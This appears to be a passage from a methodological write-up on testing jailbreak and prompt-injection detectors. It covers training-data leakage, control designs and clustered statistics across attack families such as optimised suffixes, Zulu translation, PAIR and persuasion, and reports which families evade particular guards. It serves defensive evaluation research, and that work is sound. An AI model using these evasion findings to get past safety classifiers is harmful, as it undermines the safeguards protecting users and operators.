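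The new prompts also seem to be harder, and some of their labels are questionable. Young wrote many of them as professional enquiries. Young contrasts a public prompt requesting malware that hijacks computers with a new prompt asking which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a company's security trainer could ask. In other prompts from the harmful categories, a customer wants a late refund after a grandmother's death, and someone asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. A guard model would arguably be right to classify these prompts as safe.

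The guards did worst on the 28 prompts with a business framing, with a combined error rate of 96.8%. The best guard caught only a quarter of these prompts. A guard that hadn't trained on public jailbreak prompts would probably struggle with them too. Qwen3Guard may have trained on the public prompts, but its drop in performance could also come from the change in style.

### A fall from 1.000 to 0.000

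Neves and colleagues report a more extreme drop. They tested a ready-made detector from ProtectAI on 50 prompts they generated with a language model, a mixture of prompt injections, jailbreaks and benign prompts. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on these prompts but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of 200 prompts that they believe it had not trained on. They describe this as evidence of memorisation, because the 50 prompts may repeat publicly known attacks.

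But the two sets contain different kinds of attack. JBB-Behaviors has plain harmful requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a US president. ProtectAI's detector was built for prompt injections. In Fomin's test, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests, even though those came from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also public. The detector misses such requests whether or not they are new, which would be enough to explain its score of zero on JBB-Behaviors.

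The perfect score is also weak evidence of memorisation because the set has only 50 prompts. A detector that was right on 98% of such prompts would get all 50 right about 36% of the time.

The F1 of 0.000 probably comes from a fixed threshold, although Neves and colleagues describe the scores as the highest that each detector reached at any threshold. Half of the prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give a precision of 0.5, a detection rate of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The highest F1 at any threshold can't be lower than that. The detector's AUROC of 0.600 suggests that it ranked the prompts slightly better than chance.

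### Separating leaks from difficulty

To find out how much of a drop comes from a leak, a tester can run the public and new prompts through a second detector that has certainly not trained on the public ones. If the new prompts are harder, its detection rate should fall too, and the tester can use that fall to estimate how far the first detector's score would have dropped without a leak.

The new prompts should match the public ones in style. For each public prompt, the tester writes one that uses the same attack method and asks for the same kind of harm at about the same length, but with a different request and new wording. Rewording the public prompt isn't enough, because a detector that memorised the original may also recognise the paraphrase. Angulo and colleagues recommend fixing the rules for such changes before scoring anything. As a check, the tester can train a simple text classifier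 to tell the public prompts from the new ones, and it should do little better than chance.

Each detector keeps the same threshold throughout, and the tester counts only attacks, so that the share of benign prompts has no effect. Then

estimated effect of the leak = (suspect's public rate − suspect's new rate) − (control's public rate − control's new rate)

where the suspect is the detector that may have trained on the public prompts and the control is the one that has not. These are invented results for a guard under suspicion and an unexposed probe:

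| Detector | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard (suspect) | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Probe (control) | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

The estimated effect of the leak is 30 − 15 = 15 points, so half of the guard's drop would come from the leak and half from the new prompts being harder. The guard's lead over the probe also shrinks by 15 points, from 20 to 5. If the probe had fallen by 28 points instead, the estimate would be 2 points, and the harder prompts would explain nearly all of the guard's drop.

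A probe is a suitable control only if the protected model hasn't been trained on the prompts either. Otherwise the probe may also benefit from the leak, which would make the estimate too low. A safer control is a detector that finished training, along with its base model, before the prompts became public. It should be about as good at catching attacks as the detector being tested for leakage. Using several controls would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of control.

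The estimate needs many prompts because it combines four detection rates, each with its own sampling error. With 500 public and 500 new attacks, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 8 points if the four errors are independent. With 500 public attacks and 145 new ones, the size of Young's new set, the margin grows to about 12 points, nearly as large as the estimated effect. The true margin is usually somewhat smaller because both detectors are tested on the same prompts.

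The 15-point estimate also assumes, less obviously, that harder prompts would lower both detectors' detection rates by the same number of percentage points. Harder prompts might instead reduce both detectors' odds of detection by the same factor. The probe's odds fell from 70:30 to 55:45, or by about 48%. If the guard's odds had fallen by the same proportion, it would have caught about 82% of the new attacks. It caught 60%, so the estimated effect of the leak would be 22 points instead of 15. The two estimates will be closer if the control's detection rate on the public prompts is close to that of the detector suspected of training on them.

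Young's results show why the choice of control matters. LlamaGuard-3-8B's detection rate barely changed, so using it as a control for Qwen3Guard would attribute about 55 points of Qwen3Guard's drop to leakage. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has established that LlamaGuard was unexposed to the public attacks, and because it caught only about 22% of them, which left its rate much less room to fall.

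When testers train the detector themselves, they can measure the effect of a leak directly with a simpler experiment. They add a random half of the public attacks to the training data and test the detector on both halves. Because the split is random, the halves should be equally difficult. If the detector catches 94% of the attacks it trained on and 81% of the others, the leak raised its detection rate by 13 percentage points. Running the experiment with a probe and a fine-tuned text classifier would show which gains more from a leak of the same size, but not whether a released guard model's training data contained a leak.

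## Whether the guard model was trained on the attacks under test

An overlap audit is a search of a guard model's training data for copies of the test prompts. A guard model can pass this audit and still have trained on thousands of jailbreaks made by the same method, which makes the test prompts much easier to catch. A tester who hasn't also checked for training on the same attack family can't claim that the attack was new to the guard.

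WildGuard is a clear case because its developers published both the training data and the method. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how they searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for harmful prompts and had GPT-4 separate each request from the jailbreak tactics around it. They then disguised plain requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics each. The 86,759 training examples include more than 11,000 of these disguised harmful prompts. They also include about as many disguised harmless prompts, which should stop the guard from treating the disguise itself as proof of harm.

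The developers built their test set, WildGuardTest, from 1,725 more examples produced by the same pipeline. Even if none of those prompts appears in the training data, WildGuard has an advantage over any detector that wasn't trained on the pipeline's attack tactics.

### What a guard loses without the family

Rao and colleagues measured part of that advantage by retraining WildGuard without the disguised synthetic prompts. Its F1 on the disguised prompts in WildGuardTest fell from 85.5 to 77.1. This put it behind GPT-4, which scored 81.6 when prompted to act as a judge, and cut its lead over the best other open guard from 11.0 points to 2.6.

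The disguised prompts make up nearly half of the training examples, so the loss might simply reflect having less data. But when Rao and colleagues removed the plain synthetic prompts instead, more than a third of the examples, the score on disguised prompts stayed at 85.7. The kind of data evidently mattered more than the amount. (These are F1 scores at unmatched false-positive rates, so some of the change could come from the guard becoming stricter or more lenient.)

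About 2% of WildGuard's training examples are prompts from real conversations. Leaving them out lowered its F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real users' prompts. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much exposure helps. Some of the real-conversation prompts used in training were harmless ones from the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections, so a comparison that measures false positives on WildChat could favour WildGuard for a reason unrelated to attacks.

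### What the developers disclose

Only two of the ten other moderation tools that Rao and colleagues surveyed in 2024 had public training data. For the rest, a tester has to rely on what the developers chose to describe.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million examples. One of the guard's labels is "jailbreak", which covers explicit attempts to override a model's system prompt or conditioning. The team set out to generate prompts for every label, so the guard has trained on jailbreaks of some kind, but the team names no attack method in its account of how it collected the data. The team also translated the data into 15 more languages. The languages it names do not include Zulu, which attackers use because models handle it poorly.

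IBM's guard was also trained on jailbreaks. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, had three people label each of 7,000 prompts and responses, with jailbreaking as one of the categories, and generated more jailbreaks with a model. The labellers agreed less about jailbreaking than about any other category of prompt (0.725, compared with at least 0.817). The example in their guidelines is an appeal to help hack a computer to save humanity, which has little in common with an optimised suffix. A guard trained on "jailbreaks" may therefore have seen no examples of most attack families. The paper describes only the first release, and the versions Young tested may have had different training data.

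According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta built PromptGuard 2 specifically to detect explicit jailbreaking techniques and expanded its training data to include more varied attacks. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) lists four types of harm, none of them jailbreaking, and says that Google trained the guard mainly on synthetic data. That data could still include jailbreaks, because a developer can label a role-play attack "dangerous content".

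The table sorts these disclosures by family. "Undisclosed" means that the developers described the data but not in enough detail to tell whether the guard model was trained on the attacks. "Not checked" means that we did not look for an answer, and the developers may well have given one.

| Guard model | Jailbreaks of any kind | Tactics from real chats | Optimised suffixes | Translation into Zulu |
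|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Seen | Seen | Not named, but the data are public | Not named, but the data are public |
| Qwen3Guard | Seen | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Granite Guardian (first release) | Seen | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| PromptGuard 2 | Seen | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| ShieldGemma | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
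| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

No entry is marked "unseen". Developers have little reason to list the attacks they left out of training. The closest evidence is a second-hand statement in *DecipherGuard* (2025) that Llama Guard's training data contain no jailbreak attacks. Even if that is true of one version, it may not apply to versions 3 and 4.

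A guard's score can be impossible to interpret if its developers don't disclose whether they trained it on the attacks under test. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in its stricter mode both have an F1 of 88.9. If Qwen3Guard wasn't trained on these tactics, matching WildGuard, which was, would be impressive. But the Qwen team had similar prompts available, because they used the training prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset made with the same method, to make a different model safer. They don't report whether they also trained Qwen3Guard on those prompts.

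### Adding one family to a detector's reference data

Tehabsim and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on a single family, using the detector MTK. MTK reads activations, so the results apply to guard models only by analogy.

At each layer, MTK sorts its 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the prompt it is scoring, and works out the average position of the k nearest benign ones:

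average position = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

where m_j is the number of malicious references closer than the j-th nearest benign one. Suppose k is 3. If the three closest references are all benign, their positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the average is 2. If 200 malicious references are closer than any benign one, the average is 202. MTK flags prompts whose averages across the layers look unlike those of benign prompts.

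The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA, the attack family that combines a template with an optimised suffix. None of these prompts was in the test set, so an audit for exact copies would have found nothing. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary harmful prompts from the original dataset. Each time, they reset the threshold to target a 5% false-positive rate. The detection rates below are averages over three sets of references.

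| Protected model | SAA, original references | SAA, ordinary replacement | SAA, SAA-style replacement | Other eleven families, original | Other eleven, ordinary | Other eleven, SAA-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

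On Llama-3, MTK missed nearly every SAA attack before the new references were added and caught all of them afterwards, while the ordinary replacement made almost no difference. Two variants, which apparently shuffled or randomised the suffix, also raised detection to 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna. This suggests that MTK responded to the general form of the attack and did not need particular suffixes.

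Training on SAA-style prompts reduced detection of the other eleven families by 5.8 points on Llama-3 and 7.1 on Vicuna. On Llama-2, detection of those families fell by about as much with the ordinary replacement, so the SAA-style prompts probably didn't cause the drop there. An average over all twelve families would hide the loss on Llama-3, because mean detection rises from 72.0% to 75.0%, entirely due to SAA.

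On Mistral, the new references made MTK worse at detecting SAA itself and nearly useless against everything else. It isn't clear why, but even before they were added, SAA prompts on Mistral had more malicious references nearby than benign prompts did, while on the other three models they had fewer.

Exposure can also be accidental. Three badly formatted entries among the Llama-2 references were close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random draws, MTK's AUROC on SAA tended to be higher when the references contained more such entries (a rank correlation of 0.83). The entries had little to do with MTK's low detection rate at the 5% target. Nobody would have found them by reading a list of the attack families in the data.

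A guard model would probably be less affected. MTK uses its reference prompts for every score, and SAA-style prompts made up a quarter of its malicious ones. For a guard, 200 examples might be a tiny share of the training data, and their effect spreads over billions of weights. WildGuard's loss of 8.4 points is more direct evidence about guards, but it covers a broad mixture of tactics rather than one family.

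### Four combinations of exposure

Whether the probe was trained on the attacks under test matters as much as whether the guard was. Suppose both are tested on one attack family at the same false-positive rate. The probe catches 90% of the attacks if it was trained on other examples of that family and 62% if it wasn't. The guard catches 92% with such training and 70% without it.

| | Guard trained on the family | Guard did not |
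|---|---|---|
| **Probe trained on the family** | Guard leads by 2 points (92% to 90%) | Probe leads by 20 (90% to 70%) |
| **Probe did not** | Guard leads by 30 (92% to 62%) | Guard leads by 8 (70% to 62%) |

The same two designs can produce a lead of 20 points for the probe or 30 for the guard. Only the bottom right cell directly supports a claim about which detector handles novel attacks better, while the top left cell supports a claim about known attacks. In the other two cells, the result reflects both the detectors' quality and their exposure to the attacks, but each still gives a fair estimate of how well the unexposed detector does on a new family.

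A mixed cell can support a claim about novel attacks if the detector that wasn't trained on the attacks wins, because it won despite a disadvantage. If the probe without exposure had caught 95%, it would have beaten the guard on attacks the guard was trained on. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because it assumes that exposure never hurts, and exposure did hurt MTK on Mistral.

When a guard model's developer doesn't disclose whether it was trained on the attacks under test, the tester knows only whether the probe was. A win for a probe that wasn't trained on them still counts in its favour, because any such training would have helped the guard. If the guard wins, the result shows only that it catches these attacks, which may be because it was trained on them.

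It can be hard to tell whether the detectors in a published comparison had similar exposure to jailbreaks in training. In Fomin's comparison, the probe that beat LlamaGuard on jailbreaks had not trained on the dataset under test, but it had trained on jailbreaks from other datasets. If LlamaGuard had trained on no jailbreaks, the probe had an advantage.

### Testing on attacks that neither detector has seen

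The easiest remedy is to report results on seen and unseen attack families separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) does something close to this for Meta's first Prompt Guard. It reports results on two datasets from the training distribution separately from results on others, including machine-translated jailbreaks. Families belong in a third group if the developer hasn't disclosed whether the guard was trained on them, because counting them as unseen would make the guard appear to generalise better than it does.

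A guard model may have been trained on an attack family in the test set even if the training and test data come from different datasets. Meta tested PromptGuard 2 on datasets separate from its training data to try to cover unseen attack types. But *LlamaFirewall* describes explicit jailbreak techniques as repetitive and rich in patterns, so the training and test data are likely to share many of them, though outsiders can't check because the benchmark is private.

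A tester can also use new attacks, which must have been published after the release of the guard, the model it was built from and the protected model. The protected model's release date matters because its own safety training can help a probe. The date of the probe's training matters less, because the tester can leave recent attacks out of the probe's training data. An attack first published in early 2025 would be new to WildGuard, which was described in June 2024, but might not be new to Qwen3Guard, whose report dates from October 2025. The 500 real-world jailbreaks in Young's test date from 2022 and 2023, so the developers of both guards could have trained on them.

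A recently published attack may closely resemble an older one, as TAP resembles PAIR, and developers may have known about it before it was published. A company that hosts a guard can also update it without changing its name, so a tester should record the exact version. Recent attacks may also be harder because they were designed to beat newer models, so a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean that the guard's earlier success came from training on the older attacks.

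Creating a new attack family gives the tester more control, but the family needs a new method, not just new wording. Rao and colleagues' training prompts combine tactics at random, so a role-play with an unfamiliar plot may be new to WildGuard only in its details. The tester should also apply the new method to harmless requests, to check whether a detector flags everything unfamiliar. The harmful requests should be of the same kind as those in the known families, unlike those in Young's new prompts. Once the new family is published, later guard models may be trained on it.

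Retraining an open guard without the family is the most direct test. Anyone who accepts the terms can do this with WildGuard's data. To separate the effect of the family from the effect of having less data, the tester needs a control like Tehabsim and colleagues' ordinary replacement, a version that loses the same number of randomly chosen attacks from other families. Then

effect of exposure = detection rate after random removal − detection rate after removing the family

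If the guard catches 81% of the family after random removal and 58% after losing the family, exposure was worth 23 points.

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) use a related design that works even for an attack family that nobody can isolate. They trained three versions of one guard on three datasets, including WildGuard's, and tested them on familiar data and on data from other sources. Because the guard's design and base model stay the same, a tester can compare a version that was trained on the attacks with one that wasn't, using the same prompts.

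Retraining a guard can't remove what its base model learned in earlier training. Islam and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, possibly including known jailbreaks. Attack families are also hard to remove completely from the training data when one prompt mixes up to seven tactics. The retrained guard is not the product an operator would install, so its score belongs in a controlled comparison, not in a comparison of detectors as shipped.

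### Whether exposure is unfair

When a buyer or anyone else compares detectors as shipped, a guard model's broad training is part of what makes it good. Attackers keep reusing old jailbreaks, so removing the guard's advantage from having trained on them would understate how many attacks it stops in practice.

A researcher who claims that one kind of detector generalises better needs to test on attack families that the guard model was not trained on, because the guard may have learned to recognise only the families in its training data.

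The buyer needs the researcher's result as well, because some of next month's attacks will be new. If a share q of attacks comes from new families, then

overall detection rate = (1 − q) × rate on known families + q × rate on new families

Suppose a guard catches 92% of attacks from known families and 60% from new ones, while a probe catches 75% and 72%. The guard is the better choice unless new families make up more than about 59% of attacks. That share can rise, because attackers who notice that the old methods fail have a reason to switch to new ones, and each switch brings it closer to the point where the probe does better.

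## How many attack families a verdict needs

To estimate how well a detector would do on new attack families, a tester has to generalise from the families in the test. A detector tends to catch or miss prompts made by the same method together, so testing thousands of prompts can make the estimate look far more precise than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that flags text a language model finds improbable. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in an optimised suffix, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 96% to 100% for its detection rate. When the same 100 requests were wrapped in fluent sentences, the filter blocked none.

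Their guard model was much steadier, but its results also depended on the attack. The fluent attack succeeded in 3% of attempts against it. A second method, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, succeeded in 19%, even though it had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Twelve families and 3,272 prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues published these results for the MTK detector on Llama-2, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts:

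| Attack family | Prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAA (template with optimised suffix) | 500 | 0.114 |
| Translation into Zulu | 500 | 0.034 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 500 | 0.936 |
| nanoGCG (optimised suffix) | 42 | 0.429 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 500 | 0.584 |
| IJP (jailbreaks found in the wild) | 80 | 0.963 |
| JailJudge (prompts from a benchmark) | 500 | 0.548 |
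| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 500 | 0.768 |
| TAP (rewriting by another model) | 50 | 0.800 |
| PAP (persuasion, written by GPT-3.5) | 19 | 0.737 |
| PAP (persuasion, written by GPT-4) | 44 | 0.682 |
| PAP (persuasion, written by Llama-2) | 37 | 0.243 |

If all 3,272 prompts were independent, the overall detection rate would be 51.3%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. For a claim about new families, each family counts as one observation. The twelve rates have a mean of 0.570 and a standard deviation of 0.308, so the 95% interval is

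0.570 ± 2.20 × 0.308/√12 = 0.570 ± 0.196

or about 37% to 77%. (The 2.20 comes from the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of families.) The interval for the JailJudge family alone, with its 500 prompts, is only 50% to 59%.

A formula from MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, explains the difference. When observations come in groups of M, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

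1 + (M − 1)ρ

The twelve rates imply a ρ of about 0.38. With 500 prompts in a family, the factor is about 190, so the family gives as much information as about 2.6 prompts that each come from a different family. Adding more prompts to the family would barely help, because this equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 2.6. All twelve families together are equivalent to roughly 31 such prompts.

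### Whether the families are a random sample

The interval of 37% to 77% assumes that the twelve families resemble a random sample of the families the detector will face. This is doubtful, partly because three of them are variants of one persuasion method. The variants differ, since MTK caught 74% of one and 24% of another, but a single decision to include the method added all three. Averaging them into one family widens the interval to 35% to 80%. Also merging PAIR with TAP, and the two suffix attacks with each other, leaves eight families and an interval of 32% to 85%.

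A bigger problem is that all twelve families consist of published attacks. Future families may be harder to detect than any random sample of past ones would suggest, and no formula corrects for that. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for unseen jailbreak strategies.

A tester can avoid the assumption by making a narrower claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and uses different intervals for the two. If the claim covers only MTK's average over these twelve families, the only uncertainty comes from which prompts were chosen within each family, and the interval is 54% to 60%.

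### Comparing the detectors within each family

Some families are harder than others for almost any detector. A paired analysis removes much of this shared variation by taking the difference between the detectors in each family before averaging:

mean difference = (1/G) Σ (p_f − g_f)

where G is the number of families, and p_f and g_f are the probe's and the guard's detection rates on family f.

MTK's rates show how much pairing can help, although they compare one detector on two protected models. MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on Llama-3 and 57.0% on Llama-2, a difference of 17 points. If the two sets of rates came from unrelated families, the 95% interval for the difference would be −8 to 42 points. Pairing the rates by family narrows the interval to 1 to 33 points. But this result depends heavily on the Zulu attacks, which MTK caught 72 points more often on Llama-3. Without them, the difference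 falls to 12 points and the interval just includes zero. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest reporting the estimate with each group left out in turn, which would reveal this dependence.

McNemar's test also uses pairs, but at the level of prompts. If the probe alone catches b prompts and the guard alone catches c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Prompts that both detectors catch or both miss have no effect.

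The two analyses can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a tester runs a probe and a guard on six families of 500 prompts each. The probe leads by 30, 25 and 10 points on three families and trails by 5, 10 and 20 points on the other three, so its average lead is 5 points. If the probe alone catches 500 prompts and the guard alone catches 350, McNemar's statistic is 26.5. A value that large would occur less than once in a million times if the detectors were equally good on such prompts. The interval over families, however, is −16 to +26 points. The probe is almost certainly better on this mixture of prompts, but the tester has little idea which detector would do better on a seventh family.

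To allow for both kinds of variation, a tester can use a two-stage bootstrap. In each round, the tester draws six families at random from the six, with repeats allowed, and then draws 500 prompts in the same way from each chosen family. The tester then computes the average difference between the probe's and guard's results on those same prompts. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

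| Analysis | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| McNemar's test on one fixed prompt set | One detector catches more prompts of these kinds, in these proportions |
| Bootstrap of prompts within fixed families | One detector does better on average over these families |
| Bootstrap of families, then prompts | One detector does better on new families like these |

Young compared ten guard models using McNemar's test and a bootstrap of individual prompts. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy was 85.3% (interval 83.4% to 87.1%), significantly higher than that of every other guard. But its accuracy fell sharply on the new prompts in the test set, where several other guards did better. The interval was narrow because Young calculated it as if future prompts would have the same mixture of sources.

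McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed used it to evaluate a safeguard that runs several scrambled copies of each prompt. Of 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, which gave a p-value of 0.0003. But the attempts covered 100 requests, each attacked three times, and the choice of request explained about 69% of the variance in success across the study. The p-value may therefore be too low.

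### Pooled, average and worst-family scores

A tester can summarise several families by pooling all the prompts, averaging the families' detection rates or reporting the lowest rate. In this invented example, each change of summary changes the winner:

| | Probe | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play (800 prompts) | 90% | 75% |
| Translation (100 prompts) | 50% | 95% |
| Optimised suffix (100 prompts) | 40% | 20% |
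| **Pooled** | **81.0%** | 71.5% |
| **Family average** | 60.0% | **63.3%** |
| **Worst family** | **40%** | 20% |

Pooling prompts across families gives the most weight to whichever family has the most prompts. This makes sense if the proportions match an operator's traffic, but they usually reflect how easy the prompts were to collect or generate. Averaging the scores of each family suits a claim about a typical family. The worst family's score is the most relevant against an attacker who can try every method and keep the best one.

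The family average still depends on what counts as a family. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe caught 70.5% of attacks on average, and GradSafe, which compares gradients, caught 69.7%. The probe caught only 0.2% of SAA attacks, while GradSafe caught 81.2%. The benchmark includes three versions of the persuasion attack. If it had also included a second version of SAA with the same results as the first, GradSafe would have led 70.6% to 65.1%.

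Worst-family scores have a different weakness, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If a detector's true rate is 60% on each of ten families, its lowest measured rate will average about 43% with 20 prompts per family and 57% with 500. Adding families can also lower the score but never raise it. A fair comparison therefore needs the same families for both detectors and many prompts in each. The tester can use half of the prompts to find each detector's worst family and the other half to measure its rate there.

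### Clustered errors with few families

Statisticians call groups of related observations clusters, and clustered standard errors allow for the correlation within them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for comparing two models on the same questions. Applied to a probe and a guard, it is

standard error = (1/n) √( Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))² )

where n is the number of prompts, d_ic is the difference between the detectors' results on prompt i of family c (1, 0 or −1), and d̄ is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other.

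Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a single model's score on a reading test with several questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, much as a jailbreak benchmark repeats a request in several wrappings. Clustering by attack family can have a far larger effect. For MTK's pooled detection rate on Llama-2, the same method gives a standard error of about 12 points, 14 times the 0.9 points we get if we treat the prompts as independent.

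Even clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests whose true scores they knew. Standard confidence intervals, including clustered ones, and bootstrap intervals all contained the true score less often than they should have. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every sample size they tried.

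MacKinnon and colleagues warn that no number of clusters is always enough. Twenty can be fairly safe if they are similar, while 200 can be too few if one of them dominates. Very small clusters add little to the effective number. In MTK's pooled result, six families supply 92% of the prompts, so the effective number of families is closer to six than to twelve.

With a dozen families, the simplest reasonable choice is to calculate one difference per family and use the t-distribution, as in the intervals above. A bootstrap of MTK's twelve rates would give about 40% to 74%, somewhat narrower than the 37% to 77% from the t-distribution. If every family contains the same requests, results are also correlated by request. A two-way clustered variance accounts for this by adding the variances clustered by family and by request, then subtracting the variance clustered by each combination of family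 and request, which the sum counts twice.

### Seeds and reference draws

A detector's results can also change when its developers retrain it. MTK's random seed determines its reference prompts, the test attacks and the fit of its final scoring model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 seeds. On Mistral, it detected from 0% to 100% of SAA attacks, with a median of 30%. The range was just as wide when they kept the test prompts and scoring model fixed and redrew only the reference prompts.

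MTK's released settings specify one seed for each protected model, and with the Mistral seed MTK catches every SAA attack. Replacing that result with the median would lower MTK's average over the twelve families from 60.8% to about 55%. By mean AUROC, the released seeds ranked first of 50 on three models and second on Llama-2. Seeds picked without regard to their results would rank this high less than once in a million times. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but comparing MTK at these seeds with a probe trained once with an arbitrary seed would favour MTK.

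An operator who plans to install a particular trained detector needs the results for that detector, even if other training seeds would have given different results. Showing that one design is better than another requires several training runs of each, and the bootstrap should resample the runs as well as the attack families. Extra runs show how much results vary between training runs, but they add no information about families missing from the test.

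### How many families are enough

The number of families a comparison needs depends on how much the detectors' difference varies between them. If s is the standard deviation of that difference and δ is the true average lead, the number of families that gives an 80% chance of a 95% interval excluding zero is roughly

G ≈ 7.85 (s/δ)² + 2

In the example with six families, s was 20 points. With that amount of variation:

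| True average lead | Families needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 |
| 10 points | 34 |
| 5 points | 128 |

Few benchmarks have 34 families, although Kirch and colleagues studied 35 attack methods. With twelve families, a tester can expect to detect only leads of about 18 points or more. If adding another 500 prompts takes as much work as adding a new attack method with 50 prompts, the new method is nearly always the better choice.
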